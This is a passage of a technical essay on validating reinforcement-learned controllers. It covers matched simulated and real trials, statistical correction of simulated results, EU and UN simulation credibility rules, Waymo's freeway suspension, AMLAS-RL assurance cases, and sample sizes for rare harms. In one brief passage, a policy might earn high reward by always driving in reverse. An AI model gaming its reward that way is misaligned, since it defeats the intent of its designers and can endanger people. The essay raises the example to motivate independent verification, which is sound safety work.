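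A policy can have the same success rate in the simulator and on the physical machine but succeed in different trials. If it succeeds 80% of the time in both and the outcomes are unrelated, the two will agree in 68% of trials by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). To measure agreement on individual trials, testers have to match each real trial with a simulated one that has the same object, layout and starting position.

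Badithela and colleagues compared simulated and real trials of a policy that had learned to put a toy tomato on a plate and then had to handle other objects. They scored partial successes as well as complete ones, and the correlation between matched simulated and real scores was 0.72. For each real trial, they ran 20 simulated trials with slightly different positions and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck.

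They also tested a second policy. The correlation was 0.59 across four starting positions for the object, but fell to about −0.05 without the hardest position. The simulator could predict that this position was hard, but not the smaller differences among trials in the other three. A correlation therefore applies only to the mix of conditions tested, and including an obviously hard condition can raise it.

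### Learned world models as simulators

Some newer simulators learn how the world behaves instead of calculating it from equations engineers wrote. A video world model takes an image of the scene and the policy's next action and generates the images that should follow. Developers can set up a new scene from a photograph, a video or a written description, which is much quicker than building 3D models and measuring friction. According to Badithela and colleagues, earlier studies found that rankings from such models correlate well with real performance. But the models can hallucinate, and simulating physics accurately remains difficult. If a generated object slips into the gripper when the real one would have fallen, the test records a false success.

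A world model trained mostly on successful or ordinary recordings has seen few collisions, so it may be least accurate in the situations that matter most for safety. It can also share the policy's blind spots if both learned from the same recordings. Comparing simulated results with matched real trials can help reveal both problems.

Another kind of learned simulator reconstructs recorded drives and generates new camera views when the tested car leaves its recorded path. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared one such simulator with real driving at junctions by measuring how close the car came to another vehicle. The correlation between matched simulated and real results was 0.995.

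This agreement is exceptionally strong, partly because the simulator reconstructed the same scenes that the car had driven through, and the same policy drove both in simulation and in reality. If the simulated car stays close to its recorded path, the result depends largely on the positions of the other vehicles. Results for a new checkpoint that takes a different path would depend more on generated views and on the simulated reactions of other drivers, so they might agree less well with real driving.

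### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Once developers have matched trials, they can use them to correct a much larger number of simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues call their version of this method SureSim. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

estimated real success rate = simulated success rate + (1/n) Σ (real_i − simulated_i)

The first term is the average result over a large number of simulated runs. The second is the average difference between the real and simulated results in n matched trials, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. If the simulator overstates the success rate by 6 percentage points on average, the second term subtracts 6 points.

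Suppose the delivery vehicle succeeds in 95% of 2,000 simulated runs. Its developers then run 100 matched trials, with these constructed results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 86 | 8 |
| Simulated failure | 2 | 4 |

The vehicle succeeds in 94 of the simulated trials and 88 of the real ones, a drop of 6 points. Subtracting this drop from 95% gives a corrected estimate of 89%.

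Both terms contribute to the uncertainty. The variance of a single simulated result is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and dividing it by 2,000 gives 0.00002. The simulated and real results differ in ten of the 100 matched trials, so the variance of a single difference is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and dividing it by 100 gives 0.00096. Adding the two and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.1 points, or a 95% margin of about 6.2 points. The 100 real trials alone would give an estimate of 88% with a margin of 6.4 points, so the 2,000 simulated runs barely reduce the margin. Running a million more would reduce it only to 6.1 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the matched trials.

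The gain depends on how often the simulated and real outcomes agree trial by trial. The table below keeps the totals at 94 simulated and 88 real successes but changes the number of disagreements:

| Simulated success, real failure | Simulated failure, real success | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 89% | ±4.8 points |
| 8 | 2 | 89% | ±6.2 points |
| 11 | 5 | 89% | ±7.8 points |
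| Real trials only | | 88% | ±6.4 points |

In the first row, the simulator makes only one kind of mistake, and the combined estimate is as precise as one from about 180 real trials. In the third row, which is roughly what would happen if the outcomes were unrelated, the simulated runs make the estimate worse. The average error is 6 points in every row, so a developer who knew only the average couldn't tell which case applied.

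SureSim's results with the physical robot arm follow this pattern. For the policy trained on the tomato, Badithela and colleagues used matched trials of 60 objects and simulations of up to 700 more. This narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, with more than 25% fewer physical tests than the same precision would have required without simulation. For the second policy, the method saved over 20% of physical tests with all four starting positions, but none with only the three easier ones, where the correlation was close to zero.

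Luo and colleagues reduce the risk of making the estimate worse by multiplying the simulated results by a weight. If the simulator predicts real results poorly, the weight is close to zero and the estimate relies on the real trials. With the best weight, n matched trials and k further simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is:

(Var(real)/n) × [1 − (k/(k + n)) × ρ²]

Here ρ is the correlation between matched simulated and real results. For the delivery vehicle, ρ is about 0.42, and the best weight would cut the margin from 6.4 points to 5.8. The expression in brackets can't fall below 1 − ρ², however many simulations developers run. Simulation can therefore save at most a quarter of the real trials when the correlation is 0.5, and about four-fifths when it is 0.9.

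The correlation in the junction test was 0.995, and 138 matched drives plus 781 further simulated ones gave as precise an average as 807 real drives would have. The method helped far less with a four-legged robot that had learned in simulation to move at a commanded speed. Over 200 matched trials, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 further simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%.

To improve the correlation, Luo and colleagues used some of the matched trials to train a formula that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. With 50 training trials, the correlation rose to 0.62. They estimate that the benefit is equivalent to running 38% more real tests, but this seems to leave out the trials used to train the formula. Going by the variances they report, the benefit is about 6%.

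Agreement on one measure doesn't guarantee agreement on another. Luo and colleagues also used a driving simulation to predict the results of a more computationally demanding one. The correlation between the two was only about 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at junctions. Developers should therefore measure agreement on safety separately from agreement on success.

### What the correction can't do

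The matched trials have to be a random sample of the conditions in the larger simulation, or the correction may be wrong for the unmatched conditions. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 physical objects and took the additional simulated ones from public libraries of 3D models. They removed simulated objects unlike any of the real ones, but their guarantee still assumes that both sets represent the same population of objects. If the delivery vehicle's matched trials were all run in dry weather, they would give no correction for wet floors.

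Average performance is also a poor guide to rare failures. If the simulated and real outcomes agree in all 100 matched trials, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero for the difference between them. But up to about 3% of simulated successes could still be failures in reality, by the same calculation as for a run of episodes with no failures. A million simulated runs with no failures can't lower this limit. Luo and colleagues limit their method to average performance and leave rare, severe outcomes for later work.

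With few trials, developers need confidence intervals that don't rely on the usual formula. Badithela and colleagues use such intervals in SureSim. They also tested a weighted method with a different kind of interval, which seemed to miss the true average more often as they added simulations.

A correction also applies only to the checkpoint that the developers tested. Suppose the simulated floor has too much grip, and the delivery vehicle learns to take corners faster during its forklift training. The old checkpoint's success rate may have been 6 points lower in reality than in simulation, while the new one's might be 15 points lower. Applying the old correction to the new checkpoint would overstate its real success rate by 9 points, and a retention test in simulation might show no loss. Developers therefore need new matched trials after an update, at least when it changes how the vehicle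 moves.

### What UN and EU rules require

Vehicle regulators now require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. In the European Union, Part 4 of Annex III to Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, sets out the detailed requirements. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended that regulation to add rules for automated valet parking but left Part 4 unchanged.

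The regulation covers how a manufacturer manages its simulation tools, the expertise of its staff, the source of its data, the simulator's assumptions and limits, and the comparison with reality. Manufacturers must store every version of the tools they used to produce data for certification, and link each result to the version and set-up that produced it. They must also identify the settings that most affect the results. Simulations with random elements must be repeatable.

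Manufacturers choose the measures they use to compare the simulator with reality, such as how often a sensor detects an object, the vehicle's position and speed over time, or when it starts to brake. They can test the models of the vehicle, sensors and surroundings separately or together. The regulation doesn't set a minimum correlation, so manufacturers have to justify their own tolerance for the test's purpose. The strength of the evidence therefore depends largely on what they choose to compare. For example, matching the moment of braking in each run is much stronger evidence than matching the average number of collisions.

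The regulation also requires manufacturers to compare enough scenarios to show that the simulator "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside the comparison. This is hard to prove because a simulator, like a learned controller, can have a generalization gap. For example, a tyre model that is accurate on dry and damp roads may be wrong on ice.

Manufacturers have to estimate how uncertainty in the data, settings and structure of the models affects the results, and add safety margins where necessary. For structural uncertainty, the regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible. A second simulator with different errors provides such a comparison. Manufacturers record all of this in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority examines the documents and may carry out its own physical tests.

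Manufacturers may reuse results from earlier credibility assessments. This is reasonable for a model of the brakes if the brakes haven't changed. It is riskier if the manufacturer measured agreement between simulation and real operation by running a policy it has since retrained, because the new policy may reach situations where the simulator is less accurate.

The global rules that a UN forum voted for in June 2026 are not yet in force everywhere they are meant to apply. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries in the treaty behind one of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force, no earlier than the end of January 2027. The other text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a separate treaty.

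According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, an amendment proposed shortly before the vote requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. rFpro, a simulation company, adds in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft global regulation required manufacturers to estimate numerical errors and explain differences between simulated and real results.

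The UN rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. How strict they are in practice will therefore depend on how authorities interpret them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the forum may adopt a guidance document in March 2027.

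Learned controllers may need further rules. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group examine driving systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the concerns include that such a system's behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. Both problems would also make it harder to compare simulated and real runs. In the same month, the US road-safety agency NHTSA told the group that it was collecting comments for new voluntary guidance, which could include safety cases, advanced testing methods and driving through roadworks.

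### Waymo's freeway suspension

Roadworks have repeatedly caused problems for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that when the company began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, one of its software engineering directors noted that construction and police activity can be different there.

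In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides to improve how its cars handled construction zones. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

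On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. A Waymo spokesperson said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

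The ban will remain until Waymo demonstrates that it has fixed the problem. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents came after the company had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. So Waymo already knew about this type of situation and had changed its software, but its cars still met cases in service that they couldn't handle.

The reported statements from Waymo and the DMV don't explain why the software failed, so the incidents are not evidence of a faulty simulator or of forgetting. Investigators could test both explanations by reconstructing the November closures in simulation and running several versions of the software on them. If the November version stopped correctly, the simulation would be missing something that mattered on the road. If it drove into the closure, the simulator could reproduce the fault, and investigators would need to find out why earlier tests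 hadn't included a similar closure. If an older version stopped where the November version drove in, the software would have lost an ability it once had.

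## Training, test and verification plans in an assurance case

To find out whether an update made a controller lose an old ability, investigators need records of what each version trained on, which tests it passed and who chose those tests. An assurance case links these records to safety claims. AMLAS, the University of York's method for machine-learned components, specifies which records developers should make at each step and how to build an argument from them. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

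### How AMLAS builds an argument

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain the six stages of AMLAS with an invented example, a stop-sign detector for a driverless car:

| Stage | What developers have to show | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which safety requirements the component must meet, in which system and surroundings | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames |
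| 2. Requirements | That measurable targets for the model capture those requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | That the data are good enough to train and test the model | Equal numbers of images of each road sign |
| 4. Learning | That the developers built the model soundly and it passes their own tests | Choose the candidate with the best balance of missed and false detections |
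| 5. Verification | That the model meets its targets on inputs the developers didn't use | Add images of obscured signs in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still works on its final hardware, inside the full system | Repeat the verification after converting the model to a lighter format |

Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with blanks for the details of a particular system. In stage 5, even excellent test scores support only part of the argument that a model meets a requirement. The argument also depends on claims such as that the verification was independent of development, that the test data suit the requirement, and that the test platform resembles the real one.

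The translation in stage 2 can go wrong without anyone noticing. Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct and how accurately it places them into a single score. A detector could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs, so developers also have to show that reaching the target guarantees that the original requirements are met.

For stage 3, developers prepare three sets of data. They build models with the development data and choose among them with the internal test data, which therefore serve as validation scenarios. Developers have no access to the verification data until they have a model they consider fit for release. The verification data deliberately include more hard cases than the system would normally meet.

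Stage 6 applies again whenever developers install an update. It also includes monitoring, which can reveal hazards that the designers missed. When developers applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, they found during use that the tool could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so they re-examined the hazard analysis from stage 1.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* lists published safety cases for a satellite that detects wildfires, an emergency braking system and a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. The sepsis tool used reinforcement learning, but Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and say other kinds of learning need further work.

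### Plans instead of datasets

Developers of a stop-sign detector can collect and divide their images before training starts. A reinforcement learner's data don't exist until the policy acts, so AMLAS-RL replaces the three datasets with three plans:

- The training plan covers the choice of simulator, how episodes start and end, and how the developers track progress.
- The internal test plan describes how the developers evaluate the policies they have trained.
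- The verification plan describes how a separate team will look for failures. The developers can't see it while they are working on the policy.

The requirements also change, because a single action by a policy is often neither right nor wrong, unlike a claim that an image contains a stop sign. For example, driving into an unsafe zone may be acceptable if the vehicle leaves after three timesteps. Imrie and colleagues therefore judge sequences of actions, which makes the requirements for the policy nearly the same as those for the whole vehicle.

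They also advise developers to assume that the total reward shows little about behaviour beyond whether the policy is learning. A vehicle might learn to get a high reward by always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. Verifiers can catch this only if they measure something other than the reward.

### Four properties of a simulator

AMLAS sets requirements for four properties of data. In AMLAS-RL, they apply to the simulator and the way developers use it:

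- Relevance: the simulated inputs match those the policy will receive in service. For the delivery vehicle, the 48 simulated range readings should have the same errors and delays as readings from physical sensors.
- Accuracy: the simulated world responds to actions as the real one does. A given pair of wheel speeds should move the simulated and physical vehicles in the same way.
- Completeness: the simulator covers the whole operating domain. Here that means every possible arrangement of the vehicle, destination, eight unsafe zones and obstacle.
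- Balance: the policy meets each kind of situation often enough to learn from it. This depends on the training plan as well as the simulator.

Imrie and colleagues assume relevance and accuracy in their example by stating that the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. Placing every object at random gives good coverage of starting positions.

Balance is harder to secure because it changes during training. Ferguson and Law suspected that their simulated car had fewer near-collisions to learn from as it learned to avoid the obstacle. A plan that gives balanced data early in training may therefore not do so later. Developers can check by logging how often the policy visits each kind of situation throughout training. The reward also affects which situations the policy visits, but developers design it in stage 4, after setting the data requirements in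 stage 3. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap between the stages for future work.

### The delivery vehicle's results

The vehicle has three safety requirements. It must reach its destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. After the developers' 1,000 trials, a verification team ran 500 trials with random starting positions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also calculated the same quantities from a simplified mathematical model, a technique called model checking:

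| | Arrives with energy left | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 in any mission | At most 10% |
| Developers' trials (1,000) | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts (500) | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

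Imrie and colleagues take the developers' trials, the random verification trials and the model checking as consistent evidence that the vehicle meets its requirements. But they conclude from the trials that started near the obstacle that the vehicle fails the first two requirements there, and they advise returning to stage 3 to revise all three plans. The separate team had found a weakness that 1,000 random trials had not revealed.

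The evidence on arrivals is weaker than this reading suggests. The 95% interval runs from about 56.5% to 65.1% for the random verification trials and from about 51.5% to 63.7% for starts near the obstacle. Both intervals include the required 60%, so neither result shows whether the vehicle meets the requirement. With 500 trials, the team would have needed an observed success rate of about 64% to put the whole interval above 60%. If the true rate is 60.8%, the team would need about 14,000 trials to do so.

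Even a precise figure of 57.6% near the obstacle wouldn't show that the vehicle fails the arrival requirement as written. The requirement applies to missions in general, and only some start beside the obstacle, so the vehicle can arrive in fewer than 60% of those and still reach 60% overall. If the designers want at least 60% from every starting position, they have to write that into the requirement.

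The collision results are the most reassuring. With random starts, the interval for the collision rate runs from about 3.4% to 7.4%, well below the 10% limit. Near the obstacle, it runs from about 4% to 11%, so the team can't quite rule out a rate above the limit. The developers' figure of 7.56% contains an error, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials, and the number of collisions must be whole.

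The table also implies that the vehicle ran out of energy in 32% of missions in the developers' trials, since those missions ended with neither an arrival nor a collision. The requirements hardly address this failure. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep. Successful missions left an average of 161 units, so they took about 89 timesteps. When the vehicle fails to arrive in 250, it is probably getting stuck or going in circles. Training may have contributed, since episodes lasted up to 500 timesteps and the vehicle earned the same reward for progress after its energy would have run out. Plotting the routes of the failed missions would show what went wrong.

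### An average can't show that every mission is safe

The limit of 20 timesteps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but both teams report only averages. With an average of 15.51, anywhere from 0 to 369 of the 500 trials could have exceeded the limit.

An average above 20 is more informative, because at least one mission must have exceeded the limit. The average near the obstacle was 23.48, so the vehicle breaks this requirement. Since no mission lasts more than 250 timesteps, at least 4 of the 250 trials must have exceeded the limit, and probably far more did.

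Imrie and colleagues considered the vehicle's requirements clear enough to need no translation in stage 2. But the test plans replaced a limit on every mission with an average, which is much weaker. The developers already planned to record time in the zones for each episode, so they could easily have counted the missions that exceeded 20 timesteps.

The requirement also needs a maximum probability of exceeding the limit, because no number of trials can show that a learned policy never exceeds it. After 500 trials without a violation, the designers would have 95% confidence that the policy exceeds the limit in fewer than about 0.6% of such missions, and could then decide whether that is low enough for the goods.

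### Swapped labels in the model checking

For the model checking, the verification team recorded 5,000 more trials and described each moment only by the stage of the journey, the energy left and the distances to the obstacle and unsafe zones. From these records they estimated how likely the vehicle was to move from each simplified state to the next. They then used the program PRISM to calculate the probability of each outcome.

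The stage of the journey, m, is 0 when the vehicle is outside the unsafe zones, 1 when it is inside one, 2 after a collision and 3 after it arrives. The published properties for PRISM to check are:

- C1: P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6
- C2: P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1

With these definitions, C1 requires the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions and C2 requires it to arrive in no more than 10%, so a vehicle that crashed in 90% of missions would meet both requirements. Imrie and colleagues explain that C1 is meant to check arrivals and C2 collisions, so the labels 2 and 3 are swapped somewhere. The calculation probably used the correct labels, because its results (60.4% arrivals and 5.8% collisions) are close to those of the random trials.

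The published reward formula has a similar error. It subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so a collision would add 10 to the reward instead of taking 10 away. Training on that formula would have encouraged the vehicle to crash, so the low collision rate suggests that the software used the correct sign.

Such errors matter in an assurance case because AMLAS requires a justification that the formal properties represent the safety requirement. One way to test whether they do is to run the check on an obviously unsafe policy, such as one that drives straight at the obstacle, and confirm that the policy fails.

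Even with the labels corrected, the model checking adds little independent evidence, because the verification team built the model from runs of the same policy in the same simulator. The model also leaves out the vehicle's heading and speed, so it treats a vehicle about to hit the obstacle like one driving away from it at the same distance. Its average of 17.52 timesteps in unsafe zones is about two more than in the random trials. The difference may come from this simplification or from chance, and the published averages don't include the spread needed to tell.

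### What the three plans would need to add

All the trials used one simulator, and neither team tested an earlier checkpoint. The example therefore gives no evidence about forgetting, and none about transfer to another environment. The starts near the obstacle are a harder part of the conditions in which the vehicle trained, where any unoccupied position was possible. To cover forgetting and transfer, each plan would need additions:

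| Plan | To test for forgetting | To test for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Record the order of the training stages and save a checkpoint after each | List the scenario classes and simulator settings used in training, and those held out |
| Internal test | Run the old and new checkpoints on earlier scenarios, scoring success and cost separately | Choose checkpoints on validation scenarios that differ from those in training |
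| Verification | Repeat the comparison with fresh seeds and a limit on the acceptable loss, set in advance | Test new scenario classes in the same simulator, earlier ones in a second simulator, and matched trials on a physical vehicle |

If the vehicle were about to train among forklifts, for instance, the training plan would require the developers to keep the current checkpoint. The internal test plan would require tests of both that checkpoint and the newly trained version in the original yard. The verification team might then test both in a yard with two obstacles that the developers had not been told to expect.

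For this to work, the verification team needs to see the training plan, but the developers mustn't see the verification plan. After reporting the weakness near the obstacle, the verification team might next start the vehicle inside an unsafe zone with the obstacle between it and the destination.

A separate team can still overlook important test conditions. Chandra Shekar and colleagues chose the test conditions for their J-turn controller by using safety analysis methods from the car industry to work out how the manoeuvre could physically fail. The delivery vehicle's verifiers could choose theirs the same way, by working out how its goods could be damaged.

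Completeness conflicts with some of these additions. If developers train the vehicle on every class of scenario in its operating domain, as completeness suggests, verifiers have no new class left to test within that domain. They can still hold out particular combinations, such as a tight ring of unsafe zones around the destination. Alternatively, developers can train one policy without one class of scenarios to measure how well their method transfers, then train the final policy on every class. The transfer result applies to the training method, so the final policy still needs its own verification.

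Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the delivery task with a physical robot that learns in simulation. They would then have to provide evidence that the simulator is accurate.

### A safety case without the middle stages

Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied AMLAS to a finished controller that its developers had trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The controller drives a Quanser QCar, a small model car, across a four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars cross at the same time, some driving cautiously and some aggressively, and the controller's inputs don't identify which are which.

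Sivakumar used only stages 1, 2 and 6, judging stages 3 to 5 unnecessary because the developers had already prepared the data and built and tested the model. But developers use those stages to record what the policy trained on, how they chose it and who verified it. Without these records, a reader of the safety case can't tell whether any test scenario was held out. Imrie and colleagues note that Sivakumar built the case after development, from three stages, while AMLAS-RL is meant to run alongside development.

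One requirement is that the controller avoids collisions with a success rate of at least 96%. Its developers had already measured a success rate of 96.2% in 1,000 simulated runs, so it had little chance of failing a pass mark written afterwards. The margin of error is about 1.2 points, so the true rate could be below 96%. The developers also counted a run as unsuccessful if the cars blocked one another and came to a standstill, and only 0.3% of runs ended in a collision. Read literally, the requirement would allow collisions in 4% of runs, about thirteen times as many.

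As evidence, Sivakumar cites four scenarios that the developers chose to demonstrate the controller, in which every car crossed safely. Sivakumar describes these results as both hardware tests and simulations, so it is unclear how far they apply to the physical car. Sivakumar also uses the same four scenarios to support the claims that the requirements are valid, that the controller meets them, and that it still works after installation. Even if the scenarios had been chosen at random, a controller that failed half the time would pass all four about 6% of the time.

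The controller's training history shows why the missing stages matter for forgetting. The developers first trained a cautious policy among cars that followed fixed rules, where it succeeded in 96.2% of runs. They then continued training it among cautious drivers to produce a more aggressive policy, which succeeded in only 83.1% of runs when returned to the rule-following cars. A retention test is designed to detect this kind of 13-point loss, although the change in driving style was partly intended. A further round of training, among both cautious and aggressive drivers, produced the final controller. A stage 4 log would have recorded this sequence and prompted the same test on the final controller.

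Sivakumar planned a further phase to work out which parts of the safety case an update affects, but did not carry it out. That phase would be hard without the middle stages, because nobody could look up which tests the old version had passed or which conditions the new training had changed.

A team that took no part in development can still verify a finished controller for a safety case. It can write a plan, run its own scenarios and compare the results with limits set beforehand. But it can't recreate a record of the training, so if the developers kept no list of the scenarios they used, the team can't be sure that any of its own are new to the controller.

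## The argument from simulated tests to a safety claim

Simulated test results support a safety claim only together with other premises, such as that the simulator behaves like the real yard. An assurance case has to include those premises explicitly so that reviewers can challenge them.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which gives each part of an argument its own shape. A rectangle contains a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram contains a strategy, the reasoning that links a claim to the smaller claims below it. A rounded rectangle contains context, such as the meaning of "acceptably safe", and a circle contains evidence. A diamond marks a claim that still lacks support. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) uses GSN to argue for the safety of controllers that keep learning.

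The latest version of the standard, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), also lets users draw objections. Such an objection, called a defeater, is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Dialectic Extension*, a page from a GSN tool's manual, shows an objection as a "counter goal" that challenges a claim. If the objection succeeds, the user marks the claim as defeated.

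### The argument in outline

Suppose the delivery vehicle has finished its forklift training and passed its simulated tests. Its developers want to claim that the vehicle, running the new policy, is acceptably safe in its owner's yards. The context is the operational design domain and the vehicle's three safety requirements. The strategy is to argue from the simulated passes to real missions, which takes six premises:

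1. The scenarios cover the operational design domain.
2. The tests are independent of development.
3. The simulator is right about whatever decides a pass.
4. The sample is large enough for the required rate.
5. The tested policy is the deployed one.
6. Something safe happens outside the tested conditions.

In the diagram, the main claim goes at the top with its context beside it, the strategy goes underneath, the six premises go in a row below that, and the evidence for each premise goes at the bottom.

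The argument needs all six premises. If the developers are 95% confident in each, and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 74% confident that all six are true (0.95⁶). Running more episodes strengthens only the premise about sample size, so once that premise is well supported, the developers gain more by working on the weakest of the others.

### Covering the domain

The usual evidence for coverage is a table that matches every condition in the operational design domain with test scenarios. Covering combinations of conditions is harder. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) also uses the stop-sign detector as an example, and lists six features that vary: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. With three or four levels each, these features have 1,728 combinations. The original dataset had 43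 classes of sign, so covering every combination for every class would take 74,304 images, but the dataset had about 52,000. Some combinations can't occur, and developers can create synthetic images for others. But checking each feature separately can show only that the dataset has too few images of heavy rain, for example, and not that it has no images of damaged signs in heavy rain with glare.

A more serious objection is that the vehicle will meet a condition nobody listed. More tests of the listed conditions can't answer this, but records from real missions can help. If engineers sort N observed situations into kinds, and k of those kinds have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next situation is of a new kind is roughly k/N (the Good–Turing estimate). With 2,000 logged situations and six kinds seen once, it comes to 0.3%. The figure depends on how finely the engineers sort the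 situations and assumes the yards don't change. Simulated missions can't replace the real records, because a simulator generates only what its designers put in.

### Independent tests

To show independence, developers can point to dated records of who wrote the tests, what the policy trained on, and when the developers first saw any results. But separate teams can still miss the same hazards. In Hawkins's example, the developers and the verification team both work from the table of six features, which doesn't include falling snow, so both could overlook it. It is better for the verifiers to write their own list of hazards before they read the developers' list. Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. If the developers list 40 hazards, the verifiers list 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together they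 have found 46, which leaves about four. This estimate is probably too low, since people with similar training tend to think of the same hazards.

### What the simulator has to get right

Matched trials on the physical vehicle, and the records that simulation credibility rules require, are the main evidence that the simulator is accurate. It only has to be accurate enough that its errors don't change the test results. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 metres per second and starts to brake 0.5 metres from an obstacle. With friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration g, it stops within v²/(2μg), so it avoids the obstacle if μ is above about 0.41. If the simulator uses 0.6, the real floor can have nearly a third less grip without changing the result. But if the vehicle starts to brake at 0.36 metres, the threshold is 0.57, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle if the real floor had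 6% less grip than the simulated one. Developers should therefore record the margin of each pass.

Matched trials are rarest where a simulator's errors matter most, because those trials risk crashing the physical vehicle. A simulator could match a thousand ordinary missions and still be wrong about the last half-second before a collision. Testers can best address this by staging such moments with foam obstacles, at speeds and distances where the simulator predicts that the vehicle will barely stop in time or barely fail to. If the real vehicle begins to fail at about the predicted point, that is strong evidence that the simulator is accurate in the conditions that determine whether a controller passes.

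### Rare harms and sample size

For the delivery vehicle's collision limit of 10%, a small test is enough: 29 trials without a collision support it at 95% confidence. Deaths on public roads are far rarer. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to support the rate of human drivers in the United States, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of getting through a mile without a failure, and C is the required confidence, the number of failure-free miles is:

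n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.9999999891, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Testing the injury rate requires far fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough.

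"Driving to Safety" concludes that test driving alone can't establish safety before release. A large commercial fleet can cover 275 million miles, but only after release, and usually while running many versions of its software.

Developers can easily simulate many miles of driving, but this only measures the death rate in the simulator. To claim a rate of one death per 100 million miles on the road, they would have to know that fatal errors missed by the simulator occur less often than that. Checking this directly would take as much real driving as the simulation was meant to replace.

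A more promising approach is to break the harm into steps. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in 10,000 miles, the policy fails to avoid one such pedestrian in 1,000, and one collision in ten is fatal. Multiplying the three gives one death per 100 million miles. Developers can take the first and last figures from road records and support the middle one with about 3,000 collision-free simulated episodes. But this one hazard would use up nearly the whole allowance. If twenty hazards share it equally and the other two figures are the same for each, every hazard needs about 60,000 collision-free episodes, or 1.2 million in all, which is still feasible in simulation. The calculation fails if the list omits a hazard, or if the new policy drives faster and makes its collisions deadlier. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*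 (2022), Dong, Huang and colleagues also break targets for a whole system into targets for its parts. They estimate a classifier's reliability from how often each kind of input occurs and how well its answers withstand small changes to the input.

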